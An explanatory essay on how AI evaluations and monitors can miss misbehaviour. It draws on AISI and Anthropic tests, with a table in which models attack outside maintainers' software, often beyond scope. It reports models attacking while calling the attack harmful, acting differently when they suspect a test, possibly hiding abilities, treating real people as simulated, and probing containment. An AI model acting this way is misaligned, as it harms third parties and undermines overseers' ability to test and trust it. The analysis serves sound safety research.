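Anthropic has added the kind of exercise it had never tried. AISI went further and used an automated pipeline to write 100 scenarios. Each starts a model partway through a simulated hacking challenge, with a summary of failed attempts, and measures how far the model goes towards attacking someone else's software. The scenarios are diverse, but AISI built them after the incident and based them on one kind of offence, so they share the weakness of any catalogue of past attacks.

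Test results can depend heavily on the scenario. In AISI's set, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. When Anthropic reconstructed its own Mythos 5 incident, both models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Part of the gap arises because the two teams counted different acts.

Tests can also miss an attack if they question a model instead of watching it work. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted its code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every simulated run, so a test that only asked for its opinion would have passed it. When the researchers also added a section telling it not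 to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Before release, Anthropic had judged the model roughly comparable to the older Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour. AISI's scenarios separated them sharply:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
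| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons come from the models' chains of thought, which may not reflect their actual reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues treat these reasons as indicative. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model filled its context window before the exercise ended.

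GPT-5.5 failed in all 500 runs, mostly because something got in its way, and it might succeed in a test with fewer obstacles. The usual formula puts the upper limit on its success rate at 0.6%. If the five runs of each scenario tend to turn out alike, the evidence is closer to 100 trials, and the limit is 3%. Neither limit applies to an easier scenario.

### What software testers can do that others can't

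One reason to think that tests of AI monitors don't share this fault is that a researcher can restart an agent from any point in its transcript, change one fact and run it again, whereas a warehouse owner can't rerun a burglary. Järviniemi and colleagues did this 25 times for each of nine amounts of added evidence, or 225 times per model.

Rewinding a transcript and rerunning the model from there can correct a mistaken impression of its behaviour. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real, which looked like restraint. But when the company reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

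Software logs are also better records than a guard's logbook. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. AISI has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

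Records help only if somebody searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search left out a set in which models did have access, so it missed one of the four incidents even though the evidence was in the logs.

The larger search resembles a seeded test, with the four known incidents as the planted weaknesses. It found all four, but by the formula for clean results, a search with that record could still miss up to 53% of similar incidents. That limit may be too low, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

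Models can also look for weaknesses, whether or not a discovery would be impressive. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models found weaknesses when it had them attack its containment at scale. Anthropic now asks its partners to have a model probe the sandbox before an evaluation, and to confirm that the task has a solution. Models are well suited to such dull checks, one of which would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's incidents.

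A search of this kind might not have helped AISI. Three weeks before the alarm, AISI published an exercise in which models looked for configuration mistakes on its research platform. The internet access in the July evaluation was deliberate, so a search for mistakes was unlikely to flag it. An automated tester can try more attacks than a person, but somebody still has to question the owner's deliberate choices.

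### Models that notice the test

Thousands of runs may contain far fewer distinct ideas, since models tend to repeat one another. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as guards do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. The paper argues that developers should rely more on staged release and live monitoring than on tests before release.

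Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox, despite measures meant to prevent it.

In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so much more often, and they also attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of runs overall, suspects a test in 95% of them, and never attacks when it is suspicious. It then attacks in

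0.01 / 0.05 = 20%

of the runs in which it suspects nothing. The 95% is invented, but it shows how little a low average can mean.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought that real people were involved. But models have also said outside of tests that nothing is real. The agents in July said this about real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model said it in 0.76% of internal working traffic. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

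A model may also perform below its best in a test. It could be hiding an ability from the testers, but public evidence is too thin to estimate how often that happens in tests of monitors. Often the reason is more ordinary, such as a limit on how long the model can work. AISI stopped Mythos Preview's hacking exercises after 100 million tokens (fragments of text), when its performance was still improving. A monitor that works against an agent with a small token limit may therefore fail against the same agent with a larger one.

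### What public reports disclose about scope

AISI is fairly open about limits like these. When Mythos Preview failed to complete an exercise on industrial control systems, AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of research sabotage in four models. That result covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and there may have been cases that the researchers could not confirm.

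Developers disclose less about tests of their own monitors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) defines the threat it considers as a model that uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, and has a short section on red-teaming the monitoring of training. Anthropic keeps parts of the document secret, but shows them to an internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers and asks whether each redaction is appropriate. Secrecy is reasonable because a full list of what a monitor misses would help anyone who wanted to get past it, perhaps including a model that later read the list.

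Outside assessors may be able to report more. In November 2026, OpenAI let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, begin work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors will evaluate its monitoring systems as well as its models, and includes rules for scoping, disputes and publication. AISI also has a team that attacks AI companies' internal monitors.

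For now, an outsider can't tell how often such red teams miss simple strategies. The July incidents are good evidence that evaluators left simple openings in their containment. They are weaker evidence about tests of monitors, since the main classifiers were off and nobody was watching many of the runs. To measure directly how often red teams miss simple strategies, a developer could give a dated list of everything its red team had tried to an outside assessor, who could check each later incident against it.
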